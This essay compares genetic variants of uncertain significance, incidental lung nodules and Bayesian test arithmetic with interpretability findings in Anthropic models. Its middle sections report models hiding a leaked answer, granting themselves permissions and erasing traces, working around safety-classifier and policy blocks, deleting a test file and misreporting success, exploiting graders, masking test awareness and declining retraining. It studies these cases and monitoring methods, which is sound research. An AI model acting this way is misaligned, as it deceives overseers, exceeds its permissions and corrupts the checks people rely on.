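# Findings of Uncertain Significance: What Genetics and Medical Imaging Offer for Judging What Is Found Inside AI Models

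## What an uncertain finding is, in a patient and in an AI model

A finding of uncertain significance is something a test has detected that nobody can yet call harmful or harmless. Geneticists and radiologists have long dealt with such findings and have written rules for handling them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of AI models' internal activity, have recently begun to encounter something similar.

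When a laboratory reads a patient's copy of a gene in which some changes cause cancer, it may find a change that too few people carry for anyone to know whether it causes disease. Geneticists call this a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). NHS Genomics Education's *Variant of uncertain significance (VUS)*, a British guide for clinicians, gives the conventional range as a 10% to 90% probability that the variant is pathogenic (disease-causing) rather than benign (harmless).

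Another patient has a chest scan after a car crash, and the radiologist notices a small round spot, or nodule, in the lung. It is an incidental finding because it has nothing to do with the reason for the scan. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (Masci, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) reports that such nodules appear on about 30% of chest CT scans. In low-risk patients the small ones are usually lymph nodes or the remains of old infections, but a few nodules are early cancers. *Adherence to guidelines for incidental pulmonary nodules* cites a study in which doctors followed 4,181 patients with incidental nodules and diagnosed lung cancer in 249 of them, or 6%.

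The AI case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic gave to a limited set of partners in April 2026. One training task involved deleting files, but because of a bug the model had no tool for this, so it emptied them instead. As it did, an internal signal labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the workaround as a valid solution.

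In each case, nobody knows what the finding means, and every option carries a risk. A patient may have unnecessary surgery over a harmless variant, or go without extra screening for a pathogenic one, which may do more harm. NHS Genomics Education warns that a wrong classification can also harm relatives, whose care may change because of it. Radiologists also face risks whether or not they follow up. In *Knowing When to Respond to Incidental Findings*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Perry Pickhardt lists the anxiety, expense and complications that follow needless workups, while Nabile Safdar ranks a missed finding that needed follow-up among "the most serious failures of our system". In the case of the emptied files, a developer who discards the episode loses a sound piece of training data. A developer who keeps it takes the risk that Anthropic raised, that training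 on the episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction, and in principle to do the same in other situations.

### Three questions inside one uncertainty

A finding may be called uncertain because it is unclear whether the signal is real, what it means, or whether it will ever cause harm. Each question calls for different evidence.

Doctors can usually settle whether a signal is real by sequencing the gene again or repeating the scan. This is harder for interpretability researchers, because their methods can give positive results even when there is nothing to find. Neuroscientists demonstrated a similar problem in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it made many comparisons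 without correcting for their number and some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports the same kind of result for a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple detector trained on the model's internal activity still did better than a trivial guess at telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The paper proposes running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network as well, and discounting any finding that also appears there. In the paper's tests of simple detectors, this check eliminated some findings and considerably weakened others. Doctors have no equivalent control. Researchers can measure the height of the "guilt" signal directly, but that measurement doesn't establish whether the signal reflects anything the model was computing.

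A real signal can have a mundane explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, spoken or not, that it is being tested. Their tool flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, none of which was a test. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the tool had detected a real theme, but that theme was the topic of the conversation.

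Knowing what a finding means doesn't settle whether it will lead to harm. Some people carry a pathogenic variant and never fall ill, which geneticists call reduced penetrance. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have hurt the patient if left undetected, and finding one of these is called overdiagnosis. The VUS range of 10% to 90% therefore covers only the probability that a variant is pathogenic, and the chance that a particular carrier will fall ill has to be estimated separately. Similarly, even if the signal did mean that the model represented emptying the files as wrong, we still wouldn't know whether the model will do anything damaging later. One could even argue that a signal of guilt is what we would hope to find in a model that is bending a rule.

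### Why a good test can give mostly false alarms

How much a finding should worry anyone depends on how likely a problem was before the test, which is the prior probability, or what doctors also call the pretest probability. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide with examples from eye medicine, uses the example of glaucoma in south India. About 2.5% of people over 40 there have the most common form, so a patient of that age who comes to a clinic has a 2.5% probability of having it before anyone has asked a question.

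The arithmetic is easiest in whole numbers. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 medical students two probability puzzles. About a third solved the one in percentages, while 68% solved the one in counts of people. They use breast screening as an illustration. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and the mammogram detects 9 of them (90%). It also gives a false positive, an alarm where there is no disease, in 89 of the 990 healthy women (9%). That makes 98 positive results, of which 9 are cancers. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has about a 9% chance of having the disease, even though the test detects 90% of cancers.

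The likelihood ratio puts the strength of the test into one number. It is the probability of a given result in people with the disease divided by the probability of that result in people without it, here 90% over 9%, or 10. To use it, one multiplies the odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Before the mammogram, the odds are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 10 gives 10 to 99, which is the same 9% probability. A likelihood ratio of 10 is substantial evidence, since it raises the probability ninefold, but the result is still low because the probability started at only 1%.

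If the same test is given to a group in which 100 women in 1,000 have cancer, it finds 90 of them and raises 81 false alarms, so a positive result is right slightly more than half the time. This is why context matters so much in a clinic. Matthew Davenport, one of the radiologists in the RSNA article, points out that a small nodule is often benign but is more concerning in a smoker. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever, who should be compared with other people who have those symptoms rather than with the general public. Differences between groups of patients can also explain figures that seem to conflict. Masci and colleagues cite a review that found cancer in 6% to 28% of nodules between 5 and 10 mm, whereas *Biomarkers for Lung Nodule Risk Stratification* puts the risk at 1% to 2% for nodules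 of 6 to 8 mm. The size ranges differ a little, but the gap probably has more to do with which patients were counted.

The same calculation applies to a monitor inside an AI model. Anthropic tracked internal signals for deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts during training, and flagged a transcript when a signal rose above a level that about 1 in 100 comparison transcripts reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain real misconduct and that a signal flags 90 of them. At Anthropic's 1 in 100 threshold, roughly 1,000 transcripts without misconduct will also be flagged, so about 8% of the flags will be right. Watching many signals at once adds more false alarms. Anthropic used another model to sort the flagged transcripts into groups, dropped the groups in which the signal had an uninteresting cause, and had people read the most worrying of the rest.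 Each step raises the prior probability that a transcript reaching the next step contains real misconduct.

### The tools for looking inside a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with them. A **feature** is a direction in these activations that tends to be active when a given concept is present. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They then judge what an entry stands for, largely from the passages on which it is most active. The "guilt" signal was a feature of this kind. An active feature is evidence that something related to the concept is present at that point in the text, but the reason can be trivial. Anthropic had to discard cases in which the model was only reading about the concept, or was writing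 fiction in which a character expressed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders also found features that look meaningful in networks with random weights.

A **probe** is a simpler detector that researchers train on labelled examples to read one concept from the activations. It can show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe that works on one sort of model also may not work on another. In an earlier study, Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The probed signal stood out clearly, but the study suggested that the way the researchers had inserted the trigger might be part of the reason. It left open whether a model that had become deceptive by itself would show anything comparable. Without known cases of such models, nobody can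 work out how many a probe would miss.

An **activation verbalizer** is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train theirs together with a second model. The verbalizer writes a description, the second model tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone, and training brings the rebuilt activations closer to the originals. The finished pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. This procedure does not directly reward truth, and the descriptions contain invented details at a substantial rate, such as a named king whom the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several neighbouring words. The researchers could check accuracy only for claims about the text the model was reading, not for claims about what the model believes, because nobody can observe the belief.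 For those, they varied how much a situation looked like a test, and the measured awareness of being tested rose and fell as expected.

**Steering** means adding or removing a feature, or some other direction, while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. Of the methods here, it is the closest to an experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model that was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the verbalizer's description, converted the edit back into numbers and added the result to the model's activations. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though the lines were occasionally garbled. Successful steering shows that a pattern of this kind can change behaviour, but not that it did so in the original run. A failed attempt doesn't show that the pattern is harmless, because networks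 often have several routes to the same output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which researchers disabled one route and another compensated for it.

Positive results from two of these tools, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would together turn odds of 1 to 99 into roughly even odds, but only if the tools' errors are independent. A feature and a verbalizer that read the same activations may well go wrong together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. A finding in the training data, or a change in behaviour when somebody rewrites the prompt, provides more independent evidence.

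### Where opinion divides

AI authors have borrowed from medicine before, mostly the idea of a scanner. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI" and compares the developer to a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. He does not discuss what the doctor should do with a scan that nobody can interpret. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) makes the fullest use of the comparison. It proposes a clinical discipline for AI models and a scanning tool that grades findings as normal, mild, moderate or severe. Each grade comes with advice, from monitoring to intervention, but no probability. There is also no agreed standard for normal. Jeong scanned three models of similar size and found that each could look diseased if one of the others served as the healthy standard. No AI author seems to have applied the VUS classes,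 or the idea of overdiagnosis, to what researchers find inside models. Applying them is therefore an inference from medicine, and there are three views of it to consider.

One view is that developers should grade internal findings as geneticists grade variants, with a stated probability for each class, and keep the uncertain ones open until better evidence arrives. They would then neither treat the "guilt" signal as an alarm nor dismiss it. A second view is that developers should look less and report less. This follows radiologists such as Davenport, who wants trials of how best to handle incidental findings, with ignoring them as one of the options tested. A third view is that the medical schemes do not carry over at all, because they depend on things AI lacks, above all a body of past cases in which somebody eventually learned whether the patient fell ill.

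Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can find out how uncertain findings end. If they can, they can take a class of findings rated 10% likely to be harmful and check what share proved harmful. If they can't, the percentages are guesses. People also disagree about how much harm a false alarm does. A biopsy can injure a patient, while a second look at a transcript takes only a little time, but retraining a model over a misread signal could also do damage. It also matters how often uncertain findings prove harmful once the evidence comes in, because if nearly all the findings in a class prove harmless, there is little reason to keep looking.

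## What has been found inside recent AI models and could not be settled

The emptied files are one of a few examples Anthropic chose from the many its monitoring found during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In some of the other episodes, the model's written reasoning leaves little doubt about what it was doing, while in others the only evidence is a pattern in its activations. Most of the episodes come from early versions of the model, so they are better evidence of what the tools detect than of how the final version behaves.

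### How a transcript reaches a human reader

The monitoring covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Anthropic started from a list of worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). To find the features matching each concept, an automated system built pairs of texts that differed in whether the concept was present. Researchers added other features they noticed while reading individual transcripts.

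At intervals, Anthropic sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest value in each one. It flagged transcripts by applying the 1 in 100 threshold, or 99th percentile, to that value. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts, and human readers reviewed the worst of them.

This kind of cut-off picks out unusual transcripts, which are not necessarily harmful. Because it uses the highest value, one brief spike is enough to flag a transcript, and a long transcript has more chances to produce one. Anthropic doesn't say how many transcripts entered and left each stage, so outsiders can't work out what share of flagged transcripts contained real misconduct. It also doesn't report checking any transcripts below the cut-off, which would give some idea of how much the features miss.

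Anthropic sometimes repaired a training task after the monitoring exposed a problem, but it never rewarded or penalised the model for the features. Penalising a "deception" feature might teach the model to deceive without activating it, and the monitor would then be useless.

### A hidden answer, a blocked setting and the emptied files

The clearest episode happened while Anthropic's staff were using the model in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number as its own estimate without disclosing that it had seen the answer. It also widened the confidence interval, the stated margin of error around the number, and wrote in its reasoning that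 the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

The model's written reasoning is enough to show that it hid something, and the activations add some detail about how it came to do so. No worrying feature was active while the model wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was an accident, although the dictionary may also lack a feature for the relevant concept. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for holding privileged information became strongly active. When the model chose the interval, the verbalizer's description included the words "Avoid suspicion".

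In a similar episode, the model gave itself permissions it had no right to and then removed the traces. It left a code comment giving a harmless, technically plausible reason for the clean-up. The internal evidence matters more here, because the verbalizer's output for the same step was "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic has not seen cover-ups like these in the final version of the model.

The blocked setting is harder to interpret. A safety classifier, a separate program that screens the model's actions, stopped the model from writing a risky permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then immediately planned another way to get the same effect. As it wrote the plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation became active, although the text mentioned none of these. The features alone would suggest deliberate deceit, but in the verbalizer's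 descriptions, the task legitimately required the setting and leaving the last step to the user was the right decision. Anthropic concluded that the features reflected the model getting round a check, not a belief that this was wrong. The classifier blocked the second attempt too, and the model then wrote a clean script.

Anthropic's reading is plausible, but it depends on trusting a tool that can produce made-up details. The legitimacy may also have been an excuse. In the leaked-answer episode, Anthropic considered the model's claim of innocence somewhat disingenuous because a feature for rationalising theft was active at the time. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by suppressing the secrecy features and seeing whether the model still attempts the workaround, but Anthropic describes no such experiment for the blocked setting.

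The only published evidence about the emptied files is the "guilt" feature. Anthropic takes it to mean that the model represented ignoring an implied restriction as morally wrong. The restriction was not real, but the model may have had no way to tell. The feature might equally respond to any makeshift solution, or to doing a job badly. The same monitoring flagged another episode, in which a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score. A reviewer would worry about that search whatever the feature's label. The "guilt" feature is the only reason to worry about the emptied files, so that episode is the closest of the four to a VUS.

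### Unspoken awareness of a test

The remaining case concerns transcripts of automated audits, which provide much of the evidence that a model is safe. In these audits, another AI model plays the user, supplies the results of the tested model's actions and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A model that recognises the audit might behave better than it would in real use. People can read any suspicion it writes down, so Anthropic looked for awareness of being audited that appears only in the activations.

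Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario or the instructions mentioned testing or monitoring. It then ran the verbalizer at the point just before each of the model's replies and had another model grade the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. Of the model's turns in the audits, 83.0% showed no awareness, spoken or unspoken, and 9.4% were ambiguous. The other 7.6% showed awareness, and in most of these the model never mentioned it. Counting every ambiguous turn as awareness would more than double the estimate, to 17.0%. The estimate also depends on the unit counted. When Anthropic counted conversations instead of turns, 71.3% had no unspoken awareness.

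As a control, Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of real use in Claude Code, with about 2,700 turns. Seven turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness, and none showed spoken awareness. Signs of awareness were therefore about 25 times as common in audits as in real use. In the terms of the mammogram example, this is a high likelihood ratio for a turn coming from an audit, but it does not establish whether the model recognised the audit.

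The difference in subject matter between the audits and ordinary coding might by itself account for part of the gap. In one scenario, a customer of a credit union asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts and hinted at suicidal intent. The model noticed the hints and gently offered crisis-line resources. Its written reasoning treated the customer as possibly in distress, while the verbalizer described a safety test with a rubric. If a real customer had written the same messages, the right response would have been the same, and nobody knows whether the verbalizer would still have described a test. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. Two months later, in its system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it still had no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

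To test whether the awareness changes behaviour, Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview by suppressing three directions associated with being tested or watched. The model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, it misbehaved less than two of Anthropic's earlier models did without steering. These results suggest that the audits made the model look slightly safer than it was.

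The result has been hard to confirm since. Anthropic also found increases in deception and omission with Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, but the steering was strong enough to damage the quality of the output. For Fable 5 in June, Anthropic used a tenth of that strength. Only one of the three directions then had a clear effect, and some control directions, made from unrelated sentences about things like trains, increased misbehaviour by a comparable amount.

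### Why an active "wrongdoing" feature is hard to read

One would expect a model to misbehave more when a feature for wrongdoing is active. Anthropic tested this on an episode in which a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign and said so. The user insisted that it had managed before, and the model began searching for credentials that nobody had given it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout.

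The researchers reran the episode many times with this feature turned up or down. When they turned it down, the model hunted less because the idea tended not to come up, and the model carried on by ordinary means. When they turned the feature up, the model also hunted less, but because it stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other episodes, a moderate increase led to more misconduct and a larger one led to refusal.

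Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature carries both the idea of the forbidden act and a sense that the act is bad. On this account, at low levels the idea becomes more available and the model is more likely to act on it, while at high levels the disapproval has the stronger effect. Anthropic reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature are all negative and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The similarity is only 0.13, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, so this is modest support for the explanation, and the refusals are better evidence.

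This is a problem for a monitor that treats a higher value as a worse sign, because the transcripts above its cut-off may include some in which the model was about to commit misconduct and others in which it was about to refuse. How often this happens is unclear, because steering raises the feature at every position in the text, and in an ordinary run the feature may never reach the level at which refusals take over. Still, the "guilt" in the case of the emptied files could have been restraining the model, but too weakly to stop it. A developer who saw only the label and trained the model to show less guilt might weaken that restraint further.

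Emotion directions gave an even less intuitive result. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, cut them off just before the act, and let the model continue many times under steering. Steering with directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and destroy more, while frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Without any steering, positive emotion directions were also more active than usual just before destructive acts. Because the experiment and the observation agree, this is unusually good evidence for a finding of this kind. It also suggests that distress would be the wrong warning sign for reckless behaviour, at least in these sessions.

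Anthropic found that the effect of individual features on behaviour often changed during post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. A steering result from one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

### What came back in later models

In February 2026, Anthropic still described its use of interpretability tools in the safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 as experimental. Its monitoring of Mythos Preview in April was the first it had done at that scale. By June, it was running probes on every transcript during most of Fable 5's post-training.

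From Opus 4.8 onwards, Anthropic also took transcripts that other monitors had flagged for bad behaviour and gave a Claude model interpretability tools to investigate them. It told the investigator to look for places where the activations did not match the model's stated reasoning. In medical terms, the April monitoring was screening, while this is closer to examining a patient who already has symptoms. The prior probability of a real problem is higher, but an investigator told to find mismatches may also find some that mean little.

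The most solid recurring finding is that models make false statements while their activations show signs that the statements are false. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 described an image that was not there while a "missing attachment" feature was active. Fable 5 did the same in June, and the verbalizer repeatedly described the answer as a fabrication. Invented facts were again among the main themes for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, Anthropic described a session in which an early version of Claude Fable 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game. The model reported which strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code in that session.

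In each of these cases, researchers can show that the model was wrong without using interpretability tools, because the image was missing or the runs never took place. The remaining question is whether the model had some internal sign that it was wrong. Results from interpretability tools consistently suggest that it did, but they do not establish a motive. In May, Anthropic called the pattern "knowing dishonesty" but added that it wasn't necessarily strategic.

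Anthropic reported a stranger finding for Opus 5. During a task, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered handing the operation back to the user, then went ahead with a workaround. Just before it acted, the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the user had already agreed, though the user had not. Anthropic also listed this pattern for Fable 5.1. The rows are lost whether or not the descriptions are accurate, but if they are, the model was mistaken about its permission rather than defying anyone, and the remedy would be different.

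Other findings rest almost entirely on the verbalizer's choice of words. One audit of the Fable 5 model produced perhaps the most alarming wording in any of these system cards, but it is some of the weakest evidence. An investigator staged a ritual in which the model "released" its safety training, then asked whether it would consent to retraining that would prevent this in future. The model calmly declined and said it would not resort to sabotage. For the same words, the verbalizer produced "weighing sabotage" and described the company as the adversary. Anthropic warned against taking this as the model's real position, since the conversation was about autonomy and retraining and the verbalizer's output may simply have reflected that theme. Anthropic found no matching behaviour in its audits.

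Anthropic was similarly cautious when the verbalizer applied the term "self-preservation" to notes that Opus 5 wrote for its own later sessions. The descriptions were in the third person and expressed no wish to survive. Anthropic judged the pattern not concerning in itself but worth watching, much as a radiologist might recheck a small nodule on a later scan. The patterns listed for Fable 5.1 do not include it, but that list was a selection, so the omission may mean little.

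Some unspoken reasons for stopping work could be checked. Fable 5's model ended a search after a single step, although the user had asked for an exhaustive one. The verbalizer's output referred to an exhausted token budget (the amount of text the model could still process), but a counter in the transcript showed 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic concluded that the early stop was partly due to a mistaken association. In a long programming session, the verbalizer's output repeatedly described the model as tired at the points where it decided to wind down. That description could not be checked in the same way, because there is no counter for tiredness.

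### Following grader awareness to an experiment

Anthropic investigated one finding further than the rest. During training, a program or another model grades each attempt. In April, Anthropic described a task in which Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (small automated scripts). It used them anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. The model's written text contained no mention of a grader, but the verbalizer described the line as a trick to mislead one. In another task, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader had caused either act.

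Anthropic tried to count such cases for Opus 4.8. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, ran the verbalizer on fifty random positions in each, and had a Claude model judge the descriptions. In about 5% of the episodes, the model showed awareness of a grader that neither the task nor the model's own text had mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, it seemed to be adapting its work to exploit the grader. Anthropic was somewhat confident that the phenomenon was real, but didn't trust the method to give precise rates.

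In June, Anthropic ran the missing experiment on a model related to Fable 5. It divided coding tasks by how easily the model could exploit an AI grader. It found far more grader awareness in the tasks where this was easy, and awareness in those tasks rose during training. When the researchers suppressed the directions for grader awareness, the model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it had followed instructions. Its scores on behaviour also fell, as expected if the grader had been rewarding these habits.

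Of the findings in this series, this one is the closest to settled. Grader awareness affects behaviour, and the effects that Anthropic measured were mostly on presentation. Awareness was also low in real use. But it isn't the whole cause of these presentation habits, because rewriting the training tasks to look more like real use reduced them while awareness fell only modestly. Anthropic did not test the more serious possibility, that learning to please graders makes a model more inclined to exploit loopholes in general. It argued that its other safety tests would probably reveal such a tendency, unless the model's awareness of being tested, which is another open finding, had distorted those tests.

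A case from July suggests that the effects may sometimes go beyond presentation. Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count one receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the verbalizer produced "the grader likely won't care". The final report counted the receipt twice and omitted the note. Anthropic reports no steering for this episode, so the grader's influence on the report is only a reasonable suspicion.

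### How Anthropic has judged the findings

By September, Anthropic had a rudimentary grading system. For Fable 5.1 it listed ten patterns, including suppressed caveats, knowingly failing a test, and long deliberation over a harmful act that the model seemed to have already decided on. It rated each on a five-point scale for how much the internal state reveals about the model's motivations, regardless of outward behaviour, but published the list without the ratings. Unlike a VUS class, which reflects how likely a finding is to be harmful, the scale measures how informative the finding is. Overall, Anthropic concluded that the patterns matched those of earlier models and that none pointed to a significant misalignment concern.

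The patterns keep recurring, which is some evidence that they are not accidents of one model, but it is weaker evidence than independent replication. Anthropic found them with the same kind of verbalizer, mostly in early versions of its models and in transcripts already considered suspicious, and Claude models did much of the sorting. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

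Models' awareness of tests may be becoming easier to see. Anthropic reported significantly more spoken evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, and this can be read in the model's output without a verbalizer. Anthropic also still gives outward behaviour more weight than internal findings in its overall judgement. In the Fable 5.1 card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity tests.

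## The case for graded classes: how genetics sorts variants

Genetics laboratories graded variants for years before they agreed on what the grades meant. *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation* lists the five or six categories that the American College of Medical Genetics (ACMG) recommended in 2000 and again in 2007, including "reported and causative" and "unreported and may or may not be causative". These labels mix whether anyone has described the variant before with whether it causes disease. The recommendations also gave little guidance on weighing evidence, so each laboratory worked out its own method, and two laboratories could reach different answers from the same facts.

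People tended to hear "mutation" as harmful and "polymorphism" as harmless, although a mutation is any permanent change in the DNA sequence and a polymorphism is a variant with a frequency above 1%. Databases of disease variants also contained wrong classifications, some of them from peer-reviewed papers. Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015) set out replacement terms and stricter rules in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, written on behalf of ACMG and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). They hoped laboratories would report fewer variants as causing disease on too little evidence, but warned that the stricter rules might push more variants into the uncertain class.

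A larger uncertain class has a drawback, because some of the variants in it are harmful. *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes* (Garrett, Durkie and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. If a laboratory leaves a harmful variant in the uncertain class, a cancer patient may miss drugs that would probably help, and relatives can't take a test that would tell them whether they share the risk. The boundaries of the class matter because it prevents some needless operations but also leads to some missed treatment.

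### Five classes with a stated probability

The 2015 working group surveyed more than 100 laboratories in the United States and Canada, studied the written methods that eleven of them shared, and tested draft rules on variants that laboratories had already classified. It settled on five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign.

Laboratories had been using "likely" for a wide range of probabilities. Richards and colleagues defined it as more than 90% certainty that a variant is pathogenic, or that it is benign, and called the definition arbitrary. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had used 95%, but Richards and colleagues judged that clinicians and patients would tolerate slightly more error. According to *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, they also thought 90% was high enough for doctors to act on, and that laboratories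 would seldom have to downgrade a variant later. A variant with a 10% to 90% probability of being pathogenic is a VUS. The guidelines give no figure for the step from likely pathogenic to pathogenic, and later work took 99% from an earlier scheme for cancer genes.

Richards and colleagues acknowledged that for most variants nobody had the data to calculate a probability. The percentages began as definitions of what each class should mean, and nobody had measured them. A number still has an advantage over a word alone, because other people can later compare it with what happened. Laboratories adopted the classes quickly. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* cites a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories used them.

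Geneticists assign a class to a variant, not to a patient, and the class applies to a named disease and pattern of inheritance. Laner, in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, a 2026 talk, separates the probability that a variant can cause a disease from the probability that it explains a particular patient's illness. If a patient with a pathogenic variant is ill for another reason, the variant stays pathogenic. This convention lets each new patient with the variant add to the evidence about it.

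### What counts as evidence

That file often contains little evidence. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, looked at ClinVar, a public database in which laboratories share their classifications. Of its more than 4 million variants, 78% had each been submitted by only one laboratory, and most of those have probably been found in only one person. Laboratories have to rely on indirect evidence, and the 2015 guidelines list 28 criteria for it. Each criterion counts for or against pathogenicity at a set strength. Evidence for pathogenicity can be supporting, moderate, strong or very strong.

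Population frequency is the simplest kind of evidence. A variant that causes a rare disease has to be rare itself, so a frequency above 5% in a large reference database is normally enough to call a variant benign without further evidence. A lower frequency is still strong evidence that the variant is harmless if it is higher than the disease would allow. Absence from the database is much weaker evidence of harm, because everyone has many rare variants. Farris (2026), in *Clinical Variant Interpretation*, a Mayo Clinic course, puts the number at 40,000 to 250,000 per genome. The 2015 guidelines counted absence as moderate evidence of harm, but laboratories now count it as only supporting evidence.

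Laboratories can also test the patient's family. If relatives with the disease carry the variant and healthy relatives don't, that is evidence that the variant causes the disease. But relatives share long stretches of DNA, so the real cause may be a different change nearby. Distant relatives are more informative because they share less DNA. A match starts as supporting evidence and gets stronger as more affected relatives and more families fit the pattern. When affected relatives lack the variant, the guidelines treat this as strong evidence that it is benign. That evidence can still mislead when the disease is common, as cancer is, because a relative may have developed it for an unrelated reason.

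A new mutation in a child is strong evidence of harm when the child has the disease and nobody else in the family does. The evidence is only moderate if the laboratory hasn't confirmed that both tested adults are the biological parents. The symptoms also have to fit the gene. For example, a new mutation in a gene for a syndrome with distinctive facial features and limb defects is stronger evidence in a child who has them than a new mutation is in a child with developmental delay and nothing more specific.

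Researchers use laboratory tests to measure whether the altered protein still works. A well-established test gives strong evidence that the variant is harmful or that it is harmless. A test deserves more weight the more closely it matches conditions in the body. Measuring an enzyme in the patient's own tissue is better than measuring a protein grown in a dish, and testing everything the protein does is better than testing only one of its functions.

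Computer prediction was the weakest of these in 2015. The programs estimate how damaging a variant is, using evidence such as how little that stretch of protein has changed over evolution. Most were 65% to 80% accurate on known disease variants and called too many variants harmful. Richards and colleagues allowed predictions only as supporting evidence and advised laboratories never to rely on them alone. Farris notes that in laboratories today, predictions from the better programs can count as moderate evidence.

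The only criterion rated very strong in 2015 applies to a change that stops a gene from producing its protein, in a gene where losing that protein is an established cause of disease. The second condition matters because in many of the genes behind one inherited heart-muscle disease, only subtler changes cause the disease, and a variant that knocks out one copy of the gene is benign. A laboratory may therefore be certain that a gene copy is broken and still have no evidence that this causes illness.

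### From rules to points

The guidelines list the combinations of criteria that qualify a variant for each class. For instance, two strong pieces of evidence make a variant pathogenic, while one strong and one moderate piece make it likely pathogenic. A variant that meets no listed combination or has contradictory evidence is a VUS. The working group considered a points system in 2013, and most people at its workshop preferred one. The group decided against it because points would imply a more exact understanding of the evidence than the science supported.

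*Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018) showed that the list already behaved like a points system. A variant can become likely pathogenic with one strong and one moderate piece of evidence, one strong and two supporting, three moderate, two moderate and two supporting, or one moderate and four supporting. In these combinations, one piece of evidence can replace two of the next strength down. That fits a scale on which supporting evidence earns 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, so that all five combinations total 6 points.

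The value of a point follows from the class boundaries. If a variant starts at 10%, its odds of being pathogenic are 1 to 9. To become likely pathogenic it must reach 90%, or 9 to 1, which means multiplying the odds by 81. Six points have to do this together, so each point multiplies the odds by the sixth root of 81, about 2.08:

odds after the evidence = odds before × 2.08^points

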